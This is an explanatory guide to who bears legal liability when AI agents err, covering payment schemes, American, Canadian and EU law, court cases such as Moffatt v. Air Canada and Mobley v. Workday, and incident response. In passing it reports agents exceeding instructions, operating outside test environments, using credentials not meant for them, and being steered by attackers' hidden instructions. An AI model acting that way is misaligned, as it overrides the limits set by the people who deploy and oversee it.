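If the retailer sends a blue coat after selling a grey one, the retailer bears the loss, whether or not an agent placed the order. If a thief uses the shopper's stolen card number, the shopper usually pays nothing, because the big card networks voluntarily go further than federal law and don't hold cardholders liable for unauthorised transactions. For an online sale, the retailer usually bears that loss, but the shopper's bank generally bears it if the bank had verified the buyer, for example with a code in its app.

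The dispute is difficult when the agent orders a navy coat by mistake and the retailer sends the coat it ordered. The retailer did nothing wrong, and no thief was involved. The shopper can return the coat if the signed refund terms allow it. Otherwise, the shopper probably has to pay the $129, unless the card company or the agent host has promised to cover the agent's mistakes.

| Scheme | Evidence of consent | Who bears a disputed charge |
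|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol | Signed mandates | The protocol supplies evidence and leaves the loss to the rules of the card network or other payment method |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The shopper's confirmation and a limited token | The retailer remains the seller and handles refunds and chargebacks under the card network's rules |
| Visa and Mastercard agent schemes | A recognised agent and a token | The ordinary card rules apply: usually the retailer or a bank for fraud, and often the shopper for an agent's wrong choice |
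| American Express ACE | A record of the shopper's intent and a spending limit | American Express extends its own protection to agents' purchases |
| Agent logged in to a Citi account | A password | The customer, except where federal or state law overrides Citi's terms |

American Express may go furthest in protecting consumers. If its protection covers an agent's mistakes as well as fraud, the company is accepting losses that the law often leaves with consumers. It has a commercial reason to accept them, since shoppers who trust the protection will give agents their American Express cards.

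The Consumer Bankers Association suggests that private network rules could cover everyone involved, including the developers of agents. Card networks already use such rules to settle enormous numbers of disputes out of court, funded partly by the fees that shops pay. But the association warns that agents looking for the cheapest way to pay may use new systems, such as those built on stablecoins (digital currencies tied to the dollar), where fees are lower and chargebacks may not exist. A shopper who saves $2 on the $129 coat this way might lose the right to dispute the $127 payment.

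The rules leave the retailer at risk both when shoppers' agents buy from it and when its own agent pays suppliers. It should keep the mandate or confirmation for every purchase a shopper's agent makes, for at least as long as the shopper can dispute the charge, and ask its payment processor which records the card networks accept as evidence. Regulation E does not protect the retailer's own bank account. If the retailer wants an agent to pay suppliers, it could let the agent prepare payments from the main account for an employee to release in the bank's own app. For small bills, if the bank agrees, it could open a separate account holding $2,000, with no overdraft or automatic top-up, and give the agent access only to that account.

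## Liability under American and Canadian law

Regulation E sets detailed rules for disputed bank transfers. Most of an agent's other work, such as merging records or writing to customers, has no comparable rules, so American and Canadian courts have to apply older, general law. That law treats the retailer's $60,000 loss very differently from an injury to someone else.

Suppose the retailer also sells boxes of chocolates, and the younger Daniel Reyes's record noted his nut allergy. The note disappeared when the agent merged his record with his father's. The retailer later sent the son a box containing nuts, and he ended up in hospital with a $40,000 bill.

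| Body of law | Whom it reaches most easily | What the claimant must prove | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency law | The retailer | The retailer authorised the act, or led others to believe it had | Someone who dealt with the agent |
| Electronic-contract statutes | Whoever used the agent to make the deal | The agent made the deal for that party | The other party to the contract |
| Negligence | Any firm in the chain | The firm owed a duty of care, was careless and so caused harm | Someone to whom the firm owed the duty, though rarely for financial loss alone |
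| Product liability | The host, and perhaps the model provider | The agent is a product with a defect that caused harm | Someone who suffers an injury or damage to other property |

### Agency law and its limits

In agency law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, called the principal. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the company that deployed an AI agent authorised the agent's actions. Authority can be express, as when a retailer switches on a permission to issue refunds, or implied, as when the retailer has let the agent do similar work for months without intervening.

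A principal may also have to honour an act it never authorised. Suppose the retailer's agent promises a shopper an $80 refund although its instructions set a limit of $50. The retailer put the agent in charge of complaints and the shopper couldn't see the limit, so the shopper can argue that the agent had apparent authority. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by knowingly accepting its benefits. If the agent buys more coats than it was authorised to and the retailer sells them at a profit, the retailer would have difficulty disowning the purchase.

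Software is not a legal person and can't consent, owe loyalty or pay damages. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, requires a legal agent to consent to act for the principal. Its commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

The analogy to an employee is weakest for accidents. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness at work, but a claimant must show that the employee was careless. Courts judge this by what a reasonable person would have done, and it isn't clear how they would apply that test to a model. A court often won't need to, because people were involved too. If Osei, the employee who started the merge, gave a careless instruction, the retailer is responsible under the ordinary rule. The retailer can also be liable for its own poor supervision.

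### When a software vendor is the legal agent

A company can be a legal agent even though its software can't. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Derek Mobley sue Workday as the agent of the employers that used its software to collect and screen job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software since 2017 without getting one. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which supported his claim that the software was making the decisions.

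U.S. federal laws against discrimination at work define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin held that this could cover a company to which employers delegate a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, whether people or software do the work. She asked Workday's lawyers about a vendor whose tool secretly rejected everyone who had attended a historically Black college. The employers wouldn't know, so they would lack the intent required for a claim of intentional discrimination. It seemed nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be held liable as their agent.

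Lin also explained why most software vendors are not their customers' agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to find every applicant over 40 and rejects them by email, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider has taken part in the hiring decision.

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, explains that the group includes only people whose applications went through Workday's AI because an employer had turned it on, and excludes people screened only on criteria the employer chose. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Lin thought common evidence could show whether Workday's system disadvantaged older applicants, even though employers use the tools differently.

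In June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. Under that law, a company that acts for an employer can be directly liable for its own part in the discrimination.

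The applicants have not yet proved discrimination. Lin's 2024 order assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and dismissed his claim that Workday discriminated on purpose. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject wider classes that could include millions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Lin will hear the request for wider classes on March 9, 2027.

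*Mobley* does not make a host liable for a mistaken refund, because its reasoning rests on the words "any agent" in discrimination statutes. But if the retailer used the host's agent to screen job applicants, both companies could be defendants. The retailer would then need its own evidence that the screening was fair. Strydom reports that Workday's tests of one feature for bias are privileged, so Workday can withhold them from the other side.

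### Contracts that agents make

Agents that buy and sell raise a different problem, because a contract traditionally requires two parties to agree. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law adopted by every US state except New York, allows programs it calls "electronic agents" to form contracts even if nobody reviews the terms. The drafters' commentary describes such a program as a tool of whoever uses it, and suggests that courts could apply the definition to more autonomous programs if they appeared. A US federal statute and Canadian provincial statutes also recognise contracts made by electronic agents.

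If an employee asks the retailer's agent for 100 coats and it orders 1,000, the retailer can't escape the contract just because nobody approved the order. UETA has a rule on mistakes, but it protects a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program. The person can undo the transaction if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must promptly report the error, take reasonable steps to return anything they received, and not have benefited from what they received. A shopper who accidentally asks the retailer's sales agent for ten coats instead of one could use this rule. The retailer can prevent this by showing shoppers their order before accepting it.

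The retailer's own program caused the error in the order for 1,000 coats, so the ordinary law of mistake applies. The retailer would usually have to show that the supplier had reason to know of the mistake, or that enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. A supplier that had received an order for 100 coats every month for years might have reason to ask whether the larger order was a mistake.

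People who receive money by mistake generally have to return it, although they may have a defence if they have already spent it in good faith. The retailer could therefore reclaim many of its 300 mistaken refunds. It would probably write to all 300 customers, since few $80 claims justify a lawsuit.

Frankfurt Kurnit notes that courts have not settled whether a shopper has notice of a website's terms, or has given informed consent to them, when the shopper's agent clicks "I agree." UETA allows the agent to form a contract, but the shopper could still dispute an unusual clause that the shopper had not seen.

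### Negligence and financial losses

The son could bring a negligence claim against more than one firm. He might argue that the retailer gave the agent permission to merge records without review, that the host removed the dates of birth, and that the vendor's application erased the allergy note without warning. He would have to show that each firm he sued owed him a duty of care and that its carelessness contributed to his injury.

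Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to look at how a company chose its vendor, tested the agent, monitored its work and responded to incidents. What counts as reasonable care will probably change as companies gain experience. For example, Anthropic's advice to put an approval check before each consequential action could become evidence of what a careful host does.

The retailer has a weaker position because it lost money but suffered no injury or physical damage. In negligence cases, American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses and limit the parties to the remedies in their contracts. The $12,000 liability cap would then probably apply to the retailer's claim against the host. The retailer might argue that corrupted records are damaged property, but courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property.

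Suing a model provider with which the retailer has no contract would be harder still. Courts have disagreed in comparable cases. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the California Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a builder hired by its landlord for business lost to construction delays. The work was meant to benefit the restaurant. In 2020, the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a claim by Mr. Sub sandwich franchisees against Maple Leaf Foods, whose meat recall had left them short of supplies. The franchisees had no contract with Maple Leaf, but the majority thought they could have protected themselves through the contracts they did have. A provider that supplies its model to thousands of businesses looks more like Maple Leaf than like the builder.

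Courts more readily compensate financial losses when someone reasonably relies on a careless statement, under the doctrine of negligent misrepresentation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, applied this doctrine to a statement by Air Canada's chatbot.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website indicated that Moffatt could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

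Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was inaccurate or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and that this caused a loss. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, found all five. He rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", a phrase often misattributed to Air Canada. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

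Rivers awarded C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. He appears to have added up the two fares incorrectly, which cost Moffatt $10.

In an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the tribunal's ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in a commentary titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on, so a company with clear terms and stronger evidence might do better.

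The decision would help a shopper who spent money because the retailer's agent had promised a refund. But Moffatt brought the claim only against the airline, so Rivers did not have to decide what the chatbot's supplier might owe. The airline's chatbot also did no more than provide information, whereas the retailer's agent can change records and send money.

### Whether an agent is a product

Under strict liability, American courts can hold firms that make or sell a defective product liable without proof that they were careless. The son would still have to show that the agent was a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused his injury.

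Product liability developed around physical goods, and courts have often treated software as a service or as information. But in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot app Character.AI as a product for claims about its design, though not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The son could use that distinction because his complaint would be about how the agent was built to merge records.

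The son could argue that the agent's design was defective because it merged records without comparing dates of birth or asking a person. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether a safer design was feasible, and here that could be as simple as adding the date-of-birth comparison. He might also claim that the host failed to warn the retailer that a merge could erase notes. Both claims apply most clearly to the host, although the model provider might be liable as the maker of a defective component. The retailer used the agent but did not sell it, so the son would need to sue it for negligence.

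Product liability would not usually cover the retailer's $60,000 either, since courts similarly restrict claims for financial losses. Canada's common-law provinces have no general rule of strict liability for defective products, so the son would normally have to prove negligence there.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

The host might respond to the son's claims by arguing that the model decided by itself to merge the records. A California law, AB 316, has prohibited that defence since January 1, 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. That could include the model provider, the host and the retailer. It would also include the vendor if, for example, the vendor had built the agent.

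California's legislators acted against the defence even though the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, had found no example of a defendant succeeding with it. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments of September 2, 2025 clarified that a defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable and present evidence that others were at fault, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316*.

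The host could therefore argue that the son was injured because the vendor's application discarded his allergy note, or because the retailer never checked the merges. It could also argue that nobody could have predicted the merge. This comes close to the forbidden defence, but foreseeability concerns what the host knew and could have prevented. Published tests in which agents exceed their instructions will make that argument harder to sustain.

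AB 316 doesn't make the son's case easier to prove, as a group that supported the bill acknowledged. Srinivasan objects that when several companies' agents interact, AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence. Its wording appears to deny the defence to every company that developed, modified or used the AI alleged to have caused the harm, but it has no formula for dividing the loss among them.

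### The Federal Trade Commission's position

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, also rejects the idea that an AI agent can be blamed. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, he said that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool (quoted in Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Ferguson also discussed companies that had described their systems as beyond human control. Ferguson said audit trails later showed the systems carrying out instructions that someone had given them.

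These remarks suggest how Ferguson might use the FTC's existing power to sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, but they are not a rule and don't bind courts. The FTC could sue a host that advertised human approval of every refund and then let refunds through without it. The retailer and the son couldn't bring such a case themselves, because the FTC Act gives private parties no right to sue.

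Zweifel-Keegan argues that Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a de facto federal standard for logging instructions and permissions. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a conference remark, although a company under investigation would benefit from such logs.

Commentators also differ on whom Ferguson was addressing. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) presented his remarks as aimed at businesses that use agents, while Hennis notes that Reuters read them as aimed at developers. Ferguson's earlier views could support either reading. In 2024 he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews, because he thought the agency was penalising a developer for what others might do with a general-purpose tool. The FTC withdrew the order in 2025, under his leadership. But in September 2026 he suggested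 that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in real hacks.

The FTC is now investigating some of those developers, though an investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that a senior official announced plans on September 30 to demand information and testimony from executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that both companies had used to investigate incidents involving their agents. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the inquiry reportedly covers safety controls, the handling of consumer data and agents that operated outside their test environments.

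### When several firms supply the instructions

Ferguson's principle works well when a developer tests its own agent, because one company trains the model, runs the agent and gives the instruction. Responsibility for the Reyes merge is harder to assign because several firms influenced what the model did. Suppose an investigation found the following:

| Party | What it supplied | How it contributed |
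|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Osei's request to "merge duplicate records" | It did not define a duplicate |
| Agent host | A standing instruction to match names and email addresses | Relatives can share both, and the host's program had removed the dates of birth |
| Model provider | Training that made the model likely to continue without asking | The model accepted weak evidence that the records matched |
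| Application vendor | A function described as "combine two records for one customer" | The description omitted that merging could erase notes |

Hennis discusses an almost identical accident. He holds the developer responsible for any fault in the merge logic, and the customer's team responsible for granting access without a review and giving an untested instruction. This division is a reasonable start, but here "the developer" could mean the host, the model provider or the vendor.

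A person can also give an instruction without being careless. Osei made an ordinary request, and a court might decide that the host should have anticipated relatives with the same name. A firm that gave no instruction can still be at fault, as the developer of the gym's booking software may have been when it left out a permission check. In a prompt injection, the decisive instruction comes from an attacker whom the victim may never find.

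A court can instead divide responsibility by each party's fault. Suppose a California jury attributes 50% of the son's injury to the host, 30% to the retailer and 20% to the model provider. Their shares of his $40,000 hospital bill are $20,000, $12,000 and $8,000. California law lets him collect the whole bill from any one of them, and he might choose the retailer because he bought the chocolates there.

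The retailer could then ask the other two for their shares. The host's liability cap doesn't bind the son, but it probably limits what the retailer can recover from the host. If the cap is $12,000 and the provider pays its full share, the retailer bears $20,000, which is $8,000 more than the share the jury assigned it. In some other states, each defendant owes only its own share. The retailer would then owe $12,000, but if the host were insolvent, the son would bear $20,000 of the bill.

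## Duties and liability under European Union law

If the retailer and its customers were in Germany, two European laws would be relevant to the Reyes merge. The AI Act sets duties for firms that supply or use AI, and regulators enforce them with fines. It lets an injured person complain to an authority but gives no right to compensation. To seek compensation, the son would have to rely on German national law or the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026.

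### Roles under the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes between providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers of those systems. A system provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under the provider's own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Andrew wanted a place in a gym class, which is a personal purpose, so he would not have been a deployer even in Europe.

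| Party | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Document the model's abilities and limits for the host; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce large-scale risks |
| Agent host | Provider of an AI system | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI; for high-risk uses, build in logging and human oversight and assess the system before supplying it |
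| Customer (the retailer) | Deployer | Support its employees' understanding of AI; for high-risk uses, follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the agent, monitor it and keep logs |
| Application vendor | None, if an outside agent merely operates its software | None, unless it supplies the agent or part of it |

The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems intended for use in eight listed areas, such as education and employment, and safety components of certain regulated products. An agent that refunds customers and merges their records is not normally high-risk. If the retailer also asked it to rank job applicants or decide which shoppers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, those uses would be on the list.

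A high-risk system must record events automatically. The host and the retailer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so the retailer's 90-day limit on keeping full messages could be too short if those messages are part of the required logs. The host must also design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The retailer must assign this oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it, and an employee with half an hour for 1,500 approvals doesn't really meet that requirement.

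Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm VdA, the rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools, and from August 2, 2028 for systems in products. Model providers have had duties since August 2025.

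Some transparency duties already affect the refund agent. Since August 2026, the host has had to design it so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that systems on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply. An older agent that writes to the retailer's customers may therefore have needed an update this month.

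### When a customer or vendor becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, another firm can take on the provider's duties in three situations. It becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk.

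The records vendor could take on the duties of a recruitment system's maker by putting its own brand on a host's recruitment agent, but the retailer is more likely to take them on by changing an agent's purpose. Suppose the host sells its agent only for customer service, and the retailer connects it to a folder of job applications and asks for the ten best candidates. The retailer could then have all the maker's duties, including technical documentation, risk management and an assessment before use. Whether typing one unusual instruction changes a system's purpose is arguable, but setting the agent up to screen every applicant probably does.

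The July amendments require the original provider to help the new one. The host would have to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the retailer targeted technical access for testing. The host would not have to do any of this if it had "clearly specified" that its system must not become high-risk. A retailer that ignored such a restriction would have the provider's duties without the information it needed to meet them.

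If the host instead advertised an agent for "any office task", the host might be responsible from the start. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft European Commission guidelines, published in May 2026, that would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excluded high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the rest of the material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

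| What the host's materials say | What the retailer does | Probable result from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service only, consistently | Handles complaints | The host provides an ordinary system and the retailer deploys it |
| Customer service only, consistently | Screens job applicants | The retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the host need not help |
| "Any office task", with a disclaimer about recruitment | Screens job applicants | Under the draft guidelines, the host provides a high-risk system and the retailer deploys it |

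Under the draft guidelines, a host could no longer advertise a general agent for every use and disclaim the risky ones in small print. This closes part of the gap for general agents, but it also gives hosts a reason to describe their agents narrowly. The retailer should save the advertisements and instructions it relied on, because they may determine whether the retailer is a deployer or a provider.

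### The application vendor's missing role

A vendor does not become a provider or deployer under the AI Act just because an agent operates its software, since the vendor didn't supply the agent and isn't using it. The Act therefore doesn't require the records vendor to warn the agent that merging erases notes, or to save the host's trace number.

Article 25(4) may apply to some vendors. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any firm supplying tools, services or components that the system uses. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. A vendor that offers a connector to a host's recruitment agent arguably supplies such a tool. The argument is much weaker if the agent logs in through the user interface, possibly against the vendor's wishes.

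Oddly, the vendor is more likely to have duties when it builds a controlled connector than when it leaves agents to use the pages made for people, although the connector is usually safer. These duties are modest, but a vendor with no interest in high-risk uses might prefer to rule them out in its developer terms.

### Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt's criticism

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes a system with a stable purpose, whose risks its maker can assess before selling it. An agent's risks also depend on the tools it can use, the permissions it has and the software around it. For example, the host can test the refund agent thoroughly and still not know that one vendor's merge function deletes allergy notes.

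They find the same weakness in specific duties. High-risk systems must be accurate, which presupposes a correct answer, but an agent allocating scarce housing assistance may have to balance goals that people disagree about. Providers must manage risks throughout a system's life, but only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. That duty may not cover harm that emerges from an agent's interactions with other systems.

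Companies that provide the most capable models have the strongest duties. Under a voluntary code of practice, they test their models with tools and as parts of larger systems, and must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tests may make agents safer in general, but the code addresses harms on a far larger scale than 300 mistaken refunds. A host can ask the model provider about ordinary failures, since the AI Act entitles it to a good understanding of the model's limits. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act gives the host few ways to demand more detail if the answer is vague.

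They are also concerned that deployers have only light duties, even though deployers may have the most control over an agent in use. A bank that builds its own controls does have that much control, but the small retailer has less, because it can restrict access but depends on the host for approval screens, logs and the choice of model. Heavier duties for every deployer could leave that retailer responsible for things it can't change. There is a stronger case for tying duties to particular controls, so that whoever sets the agent's permissions must justify them.

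Supervision is also divided between the EU's AI Office and national authorities. Under the July amendments, the AI Office generally supervises a system if its provider, or another company in the provider's group, also provides the underlying model. It would generally supervise ChatGPT Agent, while a national authority would supervise a host that builds on someone else's model and, in either case, the retailer. After an accident involving several firms, regulators might have to share evidence before any of them could understand what had happened.

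### Software as a product

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985, but lawyers disputed whether it covered software. The revised Directive (EU) 2024/2853 expressly covers software. An AI system is a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over a network.

Several firms could therefore be liable for the son's $40,000 hospital bill:

- The host made the agent. The son could make the same argument about its design as in an American court, and the test would be whether the agent lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect.
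- The model provider made a component. It is liable if the model was defective and made the agent defective, but it has a defence if the defect came from the host's design. The host's removal of the dates of birth would support that defence.
- The vendor made the records application, which is also a product, so the son could call its merge function defective.

The vendor can be liable for its own software under the directive even if it has no role under the AI Act. It might also be liable for a defective agent that it authorised as a connected component, although making a connection technically possible, or failing to prohibit it, is not consent. This risk of liability may make a vendor hesitate to give the written consent that the retailer needs, and both firms should understand what that consent covers.

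Components include "related services", meaning digital services without which a product can't perform one of its functions. If a heater relies on an online temperature service and a fault in that service makes the heater overheat, the heater's manufacturer can be liable if the manufacturer supplied or authorised the service. The service's provider can be liable too. An agent's online address checker might also be a related service if the agent couldn't complete its work without it.

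The retailer is not a manufacturer merely because it uses the agent. A firm takes on the manufacturer's liability if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a change is substantial if it both alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment and creates or increases a hazard. Rebuilding the agent to recommend doses of medicine would probably meet that test, but changing the refund limit would not.

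As in California, the son can collect the whole amount from any liable firm. An outsider's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes him. If an attacker's hidden instructions exploited a defect in the agent and caused an injury, the host would still owe full compensation. Its contracts can't limit what it owes the injured person.

### Getting evidence from the firms

The burden of proof is on the son, as in an American court, but he can't inspect the host's system, so the directive gives him help in stages:

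1. He presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, such as the hospital record and the merged customer file. The court can then order the host to disclose relevant evidence, including its logs of the merge. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

2. If the host fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The same presumption applies if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use.

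3. If the agent was defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

4. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the court can presume a defect, causation or both. The son must show that what he wants the court to presume is likely.

The host can rebut each presumption. In the Reyes merge, it might do so with the log of what it sent to the model, but the log might instead prove the son's case. A host that deletes such a log after a few weeks may lose its best defence, because a claimant usually has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable.

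### The cut-off for frequently updated agents

The 1985 rules still govern products that reached the market before the cut-off, so an agent launched in October 2026 would normally remain under them even if it injured someone in 2028.

If a software update substantially modifies an agent after December 9, the directive treats the modified version as newly supplied at that point. A small repair would not change which rules apply, but a new model might if it let the agent do hazardous work that its host had never assessed. Hosts should record when they make such changes, since the date could determine which law applies.

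The son would sue under the German law that implements the directive, because a directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private firms. Someone injured in another member state would need to check that country's version.

### Losses outside the directive

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used even partly for work.

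| Loss caused by a defective agent | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The son's allergic reaction | Yes |
| The retailer's $24,000 in mistaken refunds | No, because it is a company's financial loss |
| The retailer's $36,000 in record repairs | No, because these are business data |
| A person's family photographs, deleted from a home computer | Yes, unless a backup restores them at no cost |
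| A freelancer's address book, used for both friends and clients | No, because the data were partly for work |
| The freelancer's laptop, used for both purposes and physically damaged | Yes |
| Customers' addresses, leaked to a stranger | No, although data-protection law may provide compensation |
| A job applicant's unfair rejection | No, although discrimination law may apply |

The directive may cover the loss of the family photographs, but the compensation may be small. Their owner could recover the cost of restoring them, but compensation for sentimental value depends on national law. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who published the program that deleted the photographs would therefore not be liable under the directive, but a company that built the program into a commercial agent could be.

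### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a firm's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it.

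The proposed directive would have helped a rejected job applicant more than the retailer, because a refund agent isn't high-risk. It would also have left the question of which losses to compensate to national law. Without the directive, claims outside product liability depend on contracts and on national law, which differs among the 27 member states.

Under Germany's general rule on negligence, a claimant must prove fault and usually can't recover a purely financial loss. The retailer's main claim for its $60,000 would therefore be against the host for breach of contract. German courts review standard terms between businesses and may refuse to enforce a liability cap in a case of gross negligence.

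Reed and colleagues see a general difficulty with fault-based claims, because responsibility for a tool or a human agent usually depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions someone took. An AI agent may choose a method that nobody predicted, but a court could still find a firm at fault if the general danger was foreseeable, as it probably was in the Reyes merge.

### Google's liability for its AI summaries

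A German court, the Munich regional court LG München I (2026), went further for false statements in a May 28 ruling on a case brought by a publishing company and one of its businesses. Google's search box had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the publisher's name. The resulting AI Overview, a summary above the ordinary search results, began with "Yes" and wrongly linked the publisher to dubious companies. One source it cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

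German law distinguishes a direct interferer, who causes an infringement, from an indirect one, who contributes to someone else's. A conventional search engine is usually indirect, so it has to act only after learning of an obvious infringement. The Munich judges treated Google as a direct interferer because its AI had made new claims that didn't appear on any of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. If Google weren't responsible, the publisher might have nobody to sue, since no other website had made those claims.

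Google argued that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that readers' ability to check a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. They issued an interim injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publisher did not seek damages, and an order to stop an infringement doesn't require proof of fault.

An interim ruling by a regional court is too narrow a basis for the conclusion in Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) that any company placing a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says". Reuters reported on June 12 that Google would appeal (*Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026), and no decision on the appeal appears to have been reported by early December.

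A Berlin court took a different view on June 1, in a case brought by a perfume maker over AI summaries that pointed shoppers to cheaper imitations. According to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*, the judges found that Google had no "decisive influence" over the answers and did not present them as its own statements. The rulings differ partly because the Berlin summaries repeated information available on other sites, while the Munich ones contained invented accusations. The Federal Court of Justice may clarify the law in a related appeal from a court in Hamm, which had based a similar duty on unfair-competition law.

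None of this establishes liability for an agent's actions. The closest case would be an action that contains a statement, such as the refund agent's email accusing a customer of fraud. The customer could use the Munich reasoning to seek an order against repeating the accusation, but would have to show whose statement it was. The Munich judges did not have to choose among several firms, because Google supplied the AI, ran it and published the result. An email sent in the retailer's name would probably count as the retailer's statement. The host might also be responsible, because it controls the agent's standing instructions.

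The Munich judges' point about control could also support a claim over a bad merge, since the retailer can't change the host's code or the provider's model. But their order only prevents repetition, so a similar order would not recover the retailer's $60,000.

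## Investigating an incident and assigning the fault

A court can divide the fault for an agent's mistake only on the basis of what the parties can still prove. Some evidence disappears within weeks and some within hours, so the retailer should plan its response before an accident happens.

### The investigation in order

1. Stop the agent and revoke its access. The retailer pauses the run in the host's product, then revokes the agent's tokens in the records application. It also replaces any other password or token that the agent could have read, because the agent may have used one that nobody meant to give it. It shouldn't ask the agent to repair the damage yet, since more changes can destroy evidence.

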